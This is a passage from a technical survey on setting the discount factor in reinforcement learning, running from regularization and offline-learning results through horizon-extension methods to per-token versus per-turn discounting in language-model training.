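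For continuous control, Amit and colleagues trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps with TD3, a method that learns a policy together with a value function. They used 20 random seeds per setting and scored each final policy by its undiscounted reward over 1,000 new episodes. The best γ was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps. Lower values generally did better with fewer steps, and for a four-legged robot called Ant the researchers point to γ = 0.8, a horizon of five steps. A robot that earns reward at every step for moving forward can learn a lot from the next five steps, but an agent in a game that gives reward only at the end cannot. L2 regularization did better than lowering γ on some robots and worse on others.

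### Uneven data

The same restriction applies to every state, whether or not its data are reliable. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is a problem. It proves that planning at γ gives the same policy as planning at γe in a model where, at every step, the agent jumps to a random state with probability (γe−γ)/γe. The distribution of these jumps must be the same for every state and action, so that the jump adds the same amount to the value of every choice and can't affect which is best. For γe = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, the probability of a jump is about 4%.

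The proof builds on *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers jumps that are equally likely to reach any state. It assumes a task that never ends, because the added constant could otherwise change the best policy.

Adding imaginary observations of random jumps to the real ones could produce the same 4%, if their number is (γe−γ)/γ times the number of real observations. An action that the agent has tried 1,000 times gets 42 imaginary observations, and one it has tried 10 times gets 0.4. Most of the imaginary observations therefore go to the well-tested action, which doesn't need the correction. Amit and colleagues noticed the same problem in their penalty, which has less influence on states that the agent seldom visits.

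Rathnam and colleagues compared this with adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action, using 5,000 data sets for each of three small problems. Adding the same number gave clearly better policies in two problems, including the random 10-state problems from Jiang and colleagues' tests, and similar policies in the third, a grid problem. They chose the starting states and actions at random with equal probability, so the data were not especially uneven.

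They also derived a separate jump probability for each action, K/(K+n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. K depends on how unpredictable the outcome is and is zero if the action always leads to the same state. Without tuning, this method came close to or beat the best single setting in the small problems. It also came close to the best single setting in a simulator of chemotherapy decisions, where a badly chosen setting could do much worse. A version for agents that learn values without a model did worse than even a fixed setting, so the method is limited for now to agents that estimate transitions.

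### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded behaviour, so if it overestimates an action that is rare in the data, it can't correct the error by trying the action. Most offline methods therefore include some pessimism, meaning that they assume rare actions are bad or avoid them.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that using a lower discount factor is a form of pessimism. It gives the policy with the best worst-case return when an adversary can, with a small probability at each step, send the agent to any state it chooses. For γe = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, this probability is again 4%. Rathnam and colleagues' result helps to explain why a lower factor is pessimistic. The destination of the jumps doesn't affect the best policy, so it may as well be the worst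 state.

Hu and colleagues first added a lower γ to methods that already had other safeguards. The next table shows results for TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the recorded actions. The data consisted of 50 recordings of moderately skilled behaviour plus a varying number of fragments of random behaviour. Scores run from roughly 0 to 100.

| Random fragments added | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Hopper, γ = 0.95 | Walker, γ = 0.99 | Walker, γ = 0.95 |
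|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 46.6 |

With clean recordings, the lower discount reduced the two-legged Walker's score by about 10 points and the one-legged Hopper's by almost nothing. With 50 or more random fragments, the lower discount produced a working policy, while the higher one produced a useless policy. A third robot, HalfCheetah, scored between 45 and 48 in every case, so the effect depends heavily on the task. In a further test, the best γ rose as Hu and colleagues added more skilled recordings. It was also higher when other regularization was stronger, as expected if a lower discount and other regularization can partly replace each other.

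They then removed the other safeguards except for a set of 50 value networks. The largest gains came on tasks with a simulated robot hand. The score for spinning a pen rose from 3.6 at γ = 0.99 to 97.1 at γ = 0.95, and the score for opening a door rose from 2.2 to 106.4 at γ = 0.9. The agent failed at moving a ball at both settings. Each result is an average of only three runs, but random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Hu and colleagues found that the best specialized offline methods still do better. They attribute this to a weakness that Rathnam and colleagues also identify, which is that a single discount factor has to serve every state and action.

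An agent that keeps playing needs less pessimism. If OpenAI Five overestimated the value of an attack, it would try the attack, lose, and correct the estimate. The offline results are therefore weak evidence for lowering γ in a game that the agent can play as often as needed.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon is also more suitable when an agent can't see everything that matters. If two situations look alike, the agent has to act the same way in both, so it has less control over what happens later and less reason to plan for it.

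They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups, so that the agent could not distinguish states in the same group. For each version, they looked for the critical discount factor, above which the best policy stops changing. This critical value tended to be lower when there were fewer groups. With one group, the agent cannot tell any states apart, and γ = 0 is as good as any other setting.

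They also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. With exact measurements, the highest discount factor they tried, 0.98, gave the best results. Lower discount factors could do better when the measurements were moderately noisy, but under heavy noise the agents failed at every discount factor. They tested only five discount factors, with none between 0.73 and 0.98, so the results don't pinpoint the best horizon.

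Dota 2 hides much of the map from each team, but an agent with a memory, such as OpenAI Five with its LSTM, can work out some of what it can't see. The agent in the merged-state experiments could use only its latest observation. For an agent with a memory, the argument for a shorter horizon applies only to the uncertainty that remains, and nobody has measured how much this should shorten the horizon in a long game.

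### When the only reward is far away

One objection is that a shorter horizon doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end of a long episode. Jiang and colleagues' argument supports this objection more than their experiments suggest. A low γ leaves few candidate policies only if one action in each state has the highest immediate reward. When only the last move is rewarded, all actions before it tie at γ = 0, so almost every policy is already a candidate. The set can't shrink as γ rises, so lowering γ from any value removes almost no policies.

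The penalty on large values works little better, because it shrinks the already tiny differences between early values but not the network's errors. A strict cutoff works even worse. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an agent learns only from segments of a fixed length, good and bad policies can become impossible to tell apart, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data.

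Hu and colleagues tested a robot that receives a reward only on reaching the goal of a maze. When they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.98, which halves the effective horizon to 50 steps, the success score changed from 87.4 to 86.7 in a small maze, from 71.0 to 73.6 in a medium one and from 37.8 to 45.7 in a large one. Only the last difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and it is surprising because the goal is furthest away in the large maze. They raised the final reward to 50 or 100 in the two larger mazes, which probably helped by offsetting some of the discounting. The reduction in γ was also modest, so the result supports fine-tuning γ in such tasks but not cutting it drastically.

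Raising γ does not reliably solve the problem of distant goals either. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) reports tests of contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to recognize which future states its actions lead to, and γ determines how far ahead those states lie. On long tasks, success rates were low at γ = 0.99, and raising γ to 0.995 or 0.999 did not close the gap to a method that plans through intermediate points. This may be because more distant examples make it harder for the network to distinguish near goals from far ones.

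Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, measured a related effect. They trained agents to reach states taken from later in a recording, again using γ to set the typical distance. They then tested every agent on nearby goals chosen by a perfect planner, so that the task was equally hard for all of them. Agents that only imitated the recordings were much worse at reaching these goals if their training goals had been more distant. Many different actions can lead to the same distant state, so a distant goal gives little information about what to do next, and the agent learns to rely on it less. Reinforcement learning agents declined less. Both studies use γ to select training examples instead of to weight rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about discounted returns.

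*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on data sets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many methods stopped improving far below the best possible performance, and the paper identifies the long horizon as the main cause. This matters for the objection because, in Jiang and colleagues' account, enough data should eventually make the full horizon the best choice. The techniques that helped reduced the number of decisions or bootstrapping steps between the agent and its goal, rather than simply discarding the distant reward.

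The evidence suggests that in a game like Dota 2, if the only reward is the result, cutting the horizon far below the length of the game would remove the signal before it removed much noise. With shaped rewards, a short horizon is viable if those rewards are a good guide to winning.

Some designers set horizons well below the length of an episode. *XQCfD* (2026), a method for learning faster from earlier data and policies, uses an effective horizon of one fifth of the episode, limited to between 20 and 200 steps. A 500-step episode therefore gets a horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99), and viewed from the first step, a reward at the end keeps 0.7% of its undiscounted weight. In a 20,000-step game, the 200-step limit would reduce that weight to about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the rule clearly suits much shorter tasks.

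### Testing whether a lower γ helps

The best γ depends on the data, the task and the other regularization in use, so the only reliable way to find it is to try several values. The search should start at the highest discount that trains at all and halve the effective horizon each time. Each value should get the same amount of data and several random seeds. Amit and colleagues needed 20 seeds to get clear results with simulated robots.

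A fair comparison scores every policy at the task discount, which in a win-or-lose game means comparing win rates. The best score among many settings is usually partly luck, so the chosen setting should be tested again on a fresh set of games. If the agent can't play new games, cross-validation on the recorded games is a reasonable alternative when there are enough of them.

The next step is to return to the highest discount and test a range of L2 penalties on the value network, with as many settings and seeds as for γ. Without this comparison, a gain from lowering γ might only mean that the value function needed some form of regularization. Amit and colleagues varied the L2 weight from 0 to 0.08 at γ = 0.999. The comparison is informative for neural networks and uneven data, but not for a table of values with even coverage, where the two methods are equivalent.

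The final step is to repeat the most promising settings with several times as much data. If regularization explains the gain, the gain should shrink and the best γ should rise.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The highest γ wins | Bias costs more than noise | Keep the long horizon |
| A lower γ wins, and L2 does not match it | The shorter horizon itself helps | Use the lower γ, and test again as data grow |
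| L2 at the highest γ does as well | The value function was overfitting | Use L2 and keep the long horizon |
| A lower γ wins by as much with more data | Something other than overfitting | Check reward sizes, episode lengths and bootstrapping errors |

Episode lengths belong in the last row because a preference for finishing early can improve a score for reasons unrelated to overfitting. When L2 and a lower γ do equally well, the longer horizon is safer, because a test set may contain too few of the late consequences that a short horizon leaves out.

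## Methods for learning over longer horizons

Sometimes a task needs a long horizon, but an agent trained with a high discount factor γ from the start learns slowly or not at all. Designers can raise γ gradually, have the agent learn values at several discounts together, or reduce the number of decisions and bootstrapping steps in an episode. In some tasks, they can also remove the discount.

### Raising γ during training

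François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on Atari games and changed the discount after every 250,000 steps:

new γ = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old γ)

Each change to the discount factor lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%, so the horizon doubles roughly every 8.6 million training steps. The discount factor reached 0.99 after 20 million training steps, so it started near 0.95 and the horizon grew from 20 steps to 100.

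The argument for starting with a low γ is that DQN's estimates are mostly wrong at first, and this keeps their errors from adding up over many steps. Once the estimates have improved, the agent can bootstrap over longer horizons with less risk. The next table gives average scores after 20 and 50 million steps.

| Game | γ = 0.99, 20M | Rising γ, 20M | γ = 0.99, 50M | Rising γ, 50M | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50M |
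|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |

The γ schedule sped up learning in Q*bert, but most of that lead had disappeared by 50 million steps. Combining the schedule with a learning rate that started at twice the usual value and fell by 2% each time γ changed gave the best scores. François-Lavet and colleagues did not test the falling learning rate with a constant γ, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from the schedule.

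Seaquest also shows a risk of starting with a low γ. Two of the five runs with a rising γ scored above 11,000 after 20 million steps, but the other three stayed near 2,600, below the worst run at constant γ. A short horizon reduces exploration, so an agent can settle on a poor strategy before γ rises. In one such case, a rule that increased random exploration allowed the agent to move past that strategy.

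The schedule did not make very high discount factors usable either. When γ kept rising past 0.99 in Q*bert and Seaquest, DQN greatly overestimated action values and its scores collapsed.

A schedule can also do worse than a constant discount. Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, trained double DQN to swing up a two-part arm in the Acrobot task, which gives a reward of −1 per step until the arm reaches its target height. Over 300 episodes, the agent averaged about 126 steps per episode with γ fixed at 0.99, but 222 when γ rose steadily from 0.80 to 0.99. This may be because a low γ gives nearly the same value to states far from the goal and states from which the agent never reaches it. At γ = 0.8, a state 20 steps from the goal is worth −4.94, and a state from which the agent never reaches it is worth −5.

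Raising γ during training is most suitable when the agent can learn something useful from nearby rewards, as OpenAI Five could from its shaped rewards. It takes almost no extra computation, but it adds two hyperparameters to tune: the starting value of γ and how fast it rises.

### Splitting a value function by horizon

An agent can also learn short-term and long-term values side by side. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, introduced a method called TD(Δ), which learns the differences between value functions at successive discounts. Let V be the value function at γ, V′ the one at the next lower discount γ′, and W = V − V′. Each value function equals the next reward plus its own discounted value of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward and leaves

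W(sₜ) = E[(γ − γ′)V′(sₜ₊₁) + γW(sₜ₊₁)]

where E is the average over possible next states. This has the same form as the equation for an ordinary value function, with (γ − γ′)V′(sₜ₊₁) in place of the reward, so the agent can learn W by bootstrapping. Adding all the differences to the value function at the lowest discount gives the value function at the highest.

If every step earns a reward of 1 and the horizons are 10, 20 and 40 steps, the three value functions are 10, 20 and 40, and the parts to learn are 10, 10 and 20. The middle part satisfies the equation, since 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.

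Splitting the value function by horizon improves learning only when the parts are trained differently from one another. Romoff and colleagues prove that with linear features, equal learning rates and matching settings of λ, the parts always add up to what ordinary learning would have produced. The short-horizon parts can instead learn faster and bootstrap after fewer steps, which reduces noise but adds bias, because their errors carry over into the longer-horizon parts. By default, each horizon is twice the one before, so 14 parts cover horizons from 1 step to 8,192.

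The experiments tested TD(Δ) with PPO on nine Atari games, using ten runs per game and a maximum discount factor of 0.99. One of the two baselines was a PPO agent whose value network had as many outputs as TD(Δ) but used only one discount factor. The table compares the better baseline with the version of TD(Δ) that bootstraps sooner in its short-horizon components.

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | Better baseline | TD(Δ) |
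|---|---|---|---|
| H.E.R.O. | 13.5 | 23,511 | 29,014 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 2,241 |
| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 13,092 |
| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 3,291 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,440 |

TD(Δ) did better than the baseline where rewards were frequent and worse in the two games where they were rarest. Splitting the value function into only two parts and lengthening the shortest horizon raised its performance in those two games to the baseline's level.

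A game that rewards only the final result gives rewards far less often than Zaxxon. At the first move of a 20,000-step game, the result has a weight of 0.05 with a horizon of 6,667 steps and 0.0025 with half that horizon. The part with the longest horizon therefore accounts for 95% of the value, leaving only 5% for the shorter-horizon parts. The Atari tests also used a longest horizon of only 100 steps, so they are weak evidence about games of this length.

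TD(Δ) suits PPO better than DQN because DQN learns from data from older versions of its policy. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) points out that multi-step targets are hard to use with such data, so it tests a one-step version of TD(Δ). That version can't use a different number of observed rewards for each part of the value function.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained agents with several discounts to imitate the hyperbolic discounting often seen in people and animals. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where k is positive. With k = 0.01, a reward keeps 50% of its weight at 100 steps and 9% at 1,000, compared with 37% and 0.004% under exponential discounting at γ = 0.99.

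Hyperbolic weights can come from an unknown risk of stopping. If the risk per step is constant but the agent doesn't know its size, surviving for a long time suggests that the risk is low, so the discount rate should fall over time. An exponential distribution over risks, with mean k, gives a weight of exactly 1/(1+kt) at time t.

Ordinary bootstrapping needs each weight to be the same multiple of the one before, which hyperbolic weights are not. But they are an average of exponential ones:

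1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k−1)

The agent therefore learns ordinary values at several discount factors, multiplies each value by its share of w, and adds the results. The values share most of one network, so each extra discount factor requires only another output layer.

In a small test, an agent chose between paths, where path i took i² steps and gave a reward of i at the end. Each episode had its own hidden risk of stopping. When these risks followed the assumed distribution, the hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount tested. When the risks followed a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 and 0.266, so the advantage depends on assuming roughly the right distribution.

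The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 Atari games, with three runs per game. An agent that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single exponential discount did about equally well. The gain therefore apparently came from training the network to predict values over several horizons, which helped it learn useful features.

Learning extra horizons this way adds little computation to an agent that already has one good discount. Acting on hyperbolic values is riskier because the agent's preference between two rewards can reverse as time passes. With k = 0.01, the agent prefers a reward of 1.5 to a reward of 1 that comes 100 steps earlier when both are at least 1,000 steps away, but it prefers the smaller reward when that reward is available immediately.

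### Discounts that depend on the state

The best horizon can differ between parts of a task. *AdaGamma* describes an agent with a small extra network that outputs a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

Training this network to reduce the one-step error fails because lowering γ can reduce the error without making any prediction better. The discount multiplies the next state's value in the target that the agent tries to match. In a test with a simulated robot, the learned discounts collapsed to about 0.911 in almost every state.

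AdaGamma instead adjusts the discount γ(s) so that r + γ(s)V(s′) matches a return with five observed rewards. That return uses a separate reference discount, so lowering γ(s) no longer automatically reduces the error. With this training, the discounts averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states as they did without it.

One experiment combined AdaGamma with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Over five seeds, the average score rose from 5,371 with γ = 0.99 to 6,908 with AdaGamma on a simulated humanoid, and from 3,101 to 4,130 on the four-legged Ant, although the Ant scores varied widely between runs. A constant discount equal to AdaGamma's average did worse than AdaGamma on both, so varying the discount between states seems to matter.

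The Chinese company JD Logistics also tested AdaGamma live, using it for four weeks to choose coupons for about half a million people while ordinary SAC chose coupons for a similar group. The AdaGamma group placed more orders per person, with almost the same spending on discounts. This is good evidence that AdaGamma works outside simulations, but it doesn't show that the method can handle very long episodes. With a maximum discount factor of 0.999, the result of a 20,000-step game has a weight of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ at the first move.

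Albelaihi and Altahhan's method, Q(γ_H), keeps the discounts fixed and varies how much each one influences the choice of action. It learns five sets of action values, with discounts from 0.70 to 0.99, and combines them in each state according to how clearly one action stands out:

1. For each action, take the midpoint between the highest and lowest of its five values.
2. Turn these midpoints into action probabilities, giving higher values more probability.
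3. Calculate how evenly the probabilities are spread. An even spread means low confidence, and a single dominant action means high confidence.
4. Give the short horizons more weight when confidence is low and the long ones more when it is high.

At zero confidence, the shortest horizon gets 54% of the weight and the longest 3%. At full confidence these shares are reversed.

In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Q(γ_H) averaged 204 steps per episode over training, 6.0% fewer than the best method with a fixed discount. In Acrobot, it needed 2.1% fewer. The comparison favoured the fixed-discount methods, because Albelaihi and Altahhan chose each one's discount after seeing the results. Weighting all five discounts equally gave 217 steps in the car task, so adjusting the weights helped. In several other tasks, a fixed discount did as well or better.

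The tasks are small, and the longest horizon was again 100 steps. The method is also sensitive to the size of rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the action values ten times as far apart, which raises the confidence and shifts weight to longer horizons even though the task hasn't changed.

Samiei and colleagues trained a network to choose the weights instead, on a 25×25 grid where the task changed twice. In the first task, collecting scattered items, the best single horizon rose from 16 steps to 32 as the items were spread more widely. The learned mixture performed close to the best single discounts, but the network favoured unsuitable discounts in five runs of the last task.

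State-dependent discounts are therefore worth trying when the useful horizon changes within a task and rewards are fairly frequent, but they add a network or a weighting rule to tune. The horizons in these tests were at most 1,000 steps, except for an undiscounted setting that Samiei and colleagues included in their small grid tasks.

### Fewer decisions and fewer bootstrapping steps

Holding each action for longer reduces the number of steps in a horizon without changing the time it covers. If OpenAI Five held each action for four of its usual steps, a 20,000-step match would take 5,000 decisions, and a 14-minute horizon would require a γ of about 0.99936 instead of 0.99984. Bootstrapping errors would accumulate over a quarter as many steps, but the agent could react only about twice a second, which could be a disadvantage in a fight.

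Multi-step updates carry reward information back through an episode in fewer bootstrapping steps, without slowing the agent's reactions. If the value function bootstraps after 64 observed rewards instead of one, information about the result of a 20,000-step game reaches the start in about 313 bootstrapping steps instead of 20,000. The objective is unchanged, but each update includes the noise of 64 rewards. Raising λ in generalized advantage estimation (GAE) has a similar effect.

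In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park and colleagues isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock. The agent had to choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a mistake sent it back to the start. It received a reward of −1 for every step until it reached the end. The researchers set γ = 1 and trained DQN on data that covered all states evenly, so neither discounting nor exploration could explain a failure.

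As the lock got longer, one-step DQN deteriorated faster than a version that bootstrapped after 64 steps. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

Park and colleagues then studied four difficult robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. Multi-step updates substantially improved results on many of them, while a network 35 times larger was not enough to master them. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, agents also needed a simpler policy. Even with perfect values, a policy has to learn which action suits each combination of state and goal, and this is more complicated for more distant goals.

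SHARSA, the paper's own method, shortens both kinds of horizon. One model, trained to imitate the recordings, proposes several states the robot could reach a fixed number of steps later. A value function picks the best of these as a subgoal, and a second imitation model chooses actions to reach it. SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them all, and more data did not always improve it.

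Multi-step updates have another drawback when the data come from a different policy. If the recorded robot wandered for 30 of the 64 steps, the update includes that delay in the starting state's value estimate, although a better policy would have avoided it. The method therefore works best when short stretches of the recordings are close to optimal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* leaves open which tasks and data sets are safe for horizon reduction.

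Zhou and colleagues found that their agents got worse at reaching nearby goals after training on distant ones. They also proved that a more distant future state never gives more information about the current action than a nearer one on the same path. It usually gives less. For example, a robot that has to move three objects to fixed places can do so in up to six orders, so the final arrangement reveals little about which object it should pick up first.

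One study measured how much a policy's action changed after small changes to the goal and to the current state. Policies trained on more distant goals were less sensitive to the goal relative to the state, even when they were then given a nearby goal. Mixing in unrelated goals had a similar effect, which supports the explanation that the policy learns to ignore uninformative goals.

Their remedy is to train a teacher on nearby goals only. A second policy then learns to reach goals at all distances while copying both the teacher's actions and the way those actions respond to small changes in the state. The method improved results across a set of 16 simulated environments, especially when the robot had to handle several objects. It is useful for agents that receive a different goal each time, but it doesn't apply to an agent that always tries to win the same game, because that agent has no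 goal input to ignore.

### Average reward instead of a discount

When a task never ends, an agent can maximize its average reward per step. The one-step error of the value function becomes

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

where r̄ is the estimated average reward. V(s) no longer estimates a discounted return but how much more than average the agent will earn in total if it starts from s. No γ is needed.

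*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik et al., 2019) argues that discounting is unsuitable for continuing tasks when the agent uses a neural network or another approximation. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that achieves the highest discounted value in every state, but an approximation often can't represent that policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may have a higher value in some states and another in others, and the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

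Comparing policies by their discounted values requires a weight for each state. An obvious choice is the share of time that the policy spends there. The weighted average of the discounted values then equals r̄/(1−γ), where r̄ is the policy's average reward, so policies are ranked by average reward whatever γ is.

Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximizing this weighted average, so γ still affects what they learn. Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of five steps. One gives a reward of 1 on the first step, and the other gives 2 on the last. The second loop gives twice as much reward per step, but the agent chooses it only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.84. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example with a threshold of about 0.80.

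The argument doesn't apply to games that end, as Naik and colleagues accept, because the total reward per episode is enough to rank any two policies. They add that methods for continuing tasks may better suit tasks with extremely long episodes and rare rewards, which they call "episodic in name only". Even if those methods do learn better, the objective is still clear, because the win rate is enough to rank two Dota 2 agents however long their matches last.

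Average reward per step can be the wrong objective for such a game. In the earlier example, plan A wins 60% of games and takes 20,000 steps per game, while plan B wins 55% and takes 15,000. If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, and games follow one another without a break, plan B earns 22% more per step. An agent that maximizes average reward would choose plan B, even though it wins less often.

Tasks with a goal need neither approach if the episode ends when the agent reaches it. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent five steps from its goal. The steps towards it cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. Without a discount, reaching the goal costs 15 and staying put has infinite cost. At γ = 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying put costs only 10, so the agent stays put.

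### Reward centering

Reward centering keeps the discount but removes a large constant from the values. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result that goes back to Blackwell. In a task that never ends, the discounted value of a state is approximately

R/(1−γ) + the state's advantage over the average

where R is the average reward per step. The first term is the same for every state, so it has no influence on which action is best, but a network still has to learn it.

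In their example, an agent moves from A to B to C and back to A forever. It earns 3 for the move from A to B and nothing for the others, so its average reward per move is R = 1.

| γ | Constant R/(1−γ) | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | A, centered | B, centered | C, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
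| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, a 2% error in the value of A is as large as the difference between the values of A and B. At OpenAI Five's final γ of 0.999841, the constant included in every value would be 6,289, while the difference would still be about 2. With centering, the network only has to learn values near 1, 0 and −1 at either discount.

The agent keeps a running average of its rewards and subtracts it from each new reward before the usual update. If that average is wrong by k, every value is wrong by k/(1−γ), so an error of 0.05 becomes 5 at γ = 0.99. The average can be wrong when the data come from a different policy, whose average reward is not the one the agent needs. For such data, Naik and colleagues adjust the average using the one-step error of the value function.

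In a queueing task, Q-learning with centering kept its performance as γ approached 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centering increased reward per step on simulated robots by an average of 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm. These percentages depend heavily on how poorly the original agent did, but the method adds so little overhead that even the smaller gains are worthwhile. Centered values also change little when γ rises, so centering could make a discount schedule smoother.

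Centering is designed for tasks that never end. When episodes can end, subtracting a positive average reward R at each step penalizes long episodes. The constant that Nguyen and colleagues subtracted in the genetic-algorithm experiments had the same effect. In a self-play game that rewards only wins and losses, the average reward is close to 0, so centering barely changes the rewards.

### Choosing a method

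For a 20,000-step game with a reward only at the end, the most promising changes are longer multi-step updates and, if slower reactions are acceptable, longer actions. Both reduce the number of bootstrapping steps between the final result and the opening moves. With frequent shaped rewards, a discount schedule or extra value outputs are also reasonable. None of these studies compared all the methods on one long game, so the table is a guide to what to test first.

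| Method | Episode length | Amount of data | Reward density | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising γ | Long | Plenty of new play | Frequent or shaped rewards | May settle on a short-sighted strategy |
| TD(Δ) | Tested with horizons up to 250 steps | New play from the current policy | At least about 5 rewards per 100 steps | Did worse when rewards were rare |
| Extra horizons as additional outputs | Any that ends | Plenty of new play | Tested mainly on Atari games | The gain varies between games |
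| State-dependent discounts | Tested mainly with horizons up to 1,000 steps | Moderate to large | Frequent rewards | More settings to tune |
| Longer actions | Thousands of steps | Any | Any, including a single final reward | Slower reactions |
| Multi-step updates | Thousands of steps | Large, with good short stretches of play | Any, including a single final reward | More noise, and bias from old data |
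| Subgoals | Thousands of steps | Very large recordings | Rare rewards for reaching goals | More models to train |
| Average reward or reward centering | Never-ending | Continuous new experience | Frequent rewards | Can change the objective if episodes end |

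## Setting the discount for language models that reason and act

A step in Dota 2 always takes the same amount of time, but a language model's steps have no fixed duration. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it works as an agent, it also acts in turns, each consisting of a message it writes, such as a search query or a command, and the reply it reads. Designers who train these models by reinforcement learning can count either tokens or turns as steps, and the choice changes the planning horizon that a given γ sets.

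### Tokens and turns

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of training environments for language models and describes three ways to define an action: a single token, a whole response, or the entire interaction from first message to last. If each token is an action, an episode can last thousands of steps. If each response is an action, answering a mathematics question is a one-step episode, so γ has no effect.

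A model writes the same amount in a 10,000-token answer as in a 20-turn task with 500 tokens per turn. Each earns a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds. The table shows the discounted value of that reward at the first step.

| γ | Effective horizon, steps | Weight at the first of 10,000 tokens | Weight at the first of 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.83 |
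| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.998 |

A discount of 0.95 is moderate for this task when applied per turn, but when applied per token it removes the reward from all but the last hundred or so tokens. At 500 tokens per turn, 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token.

Even with matching values, per-token and per-turn discounts encourage different behaviour. A per-token discount discourages long messages because each extra token reduces the present value of later rewards. A per-turn discount does not depend on message length, so a model can reduce its effect by putting more reasoning or more commands into fewer turns.

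*Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each message as one action and gives all its tokens the same advantage. *VAGEN* (2025) and *VETTA* (2026) instead apply generalized advantage estimation (GAE) to both turns and tokens, with a separate γ and λ for each. In *VETTA*, the turn-level estimate sets the credit for a message, and the token-level estimate shifts credit between its tokens. The token sequence skips text that the model only reads, so a long search result does not count toward the horizon. Separate discounts let a designer discourage extra turns while leaving γ at 1 for tokens.

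### Why γ is usually 1

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. Every answer ends when the model stops or reaches a length limit, so the total reward is finite without a discount. The designer also usually wants the highest chance of a correct answer, which corresponds to a task discount of 1.

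The choice of discount also depends on the training method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the two dominant methods, has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage. GRPO needs no value function, so it has no bootstrapping errors that a lower γ could limit.

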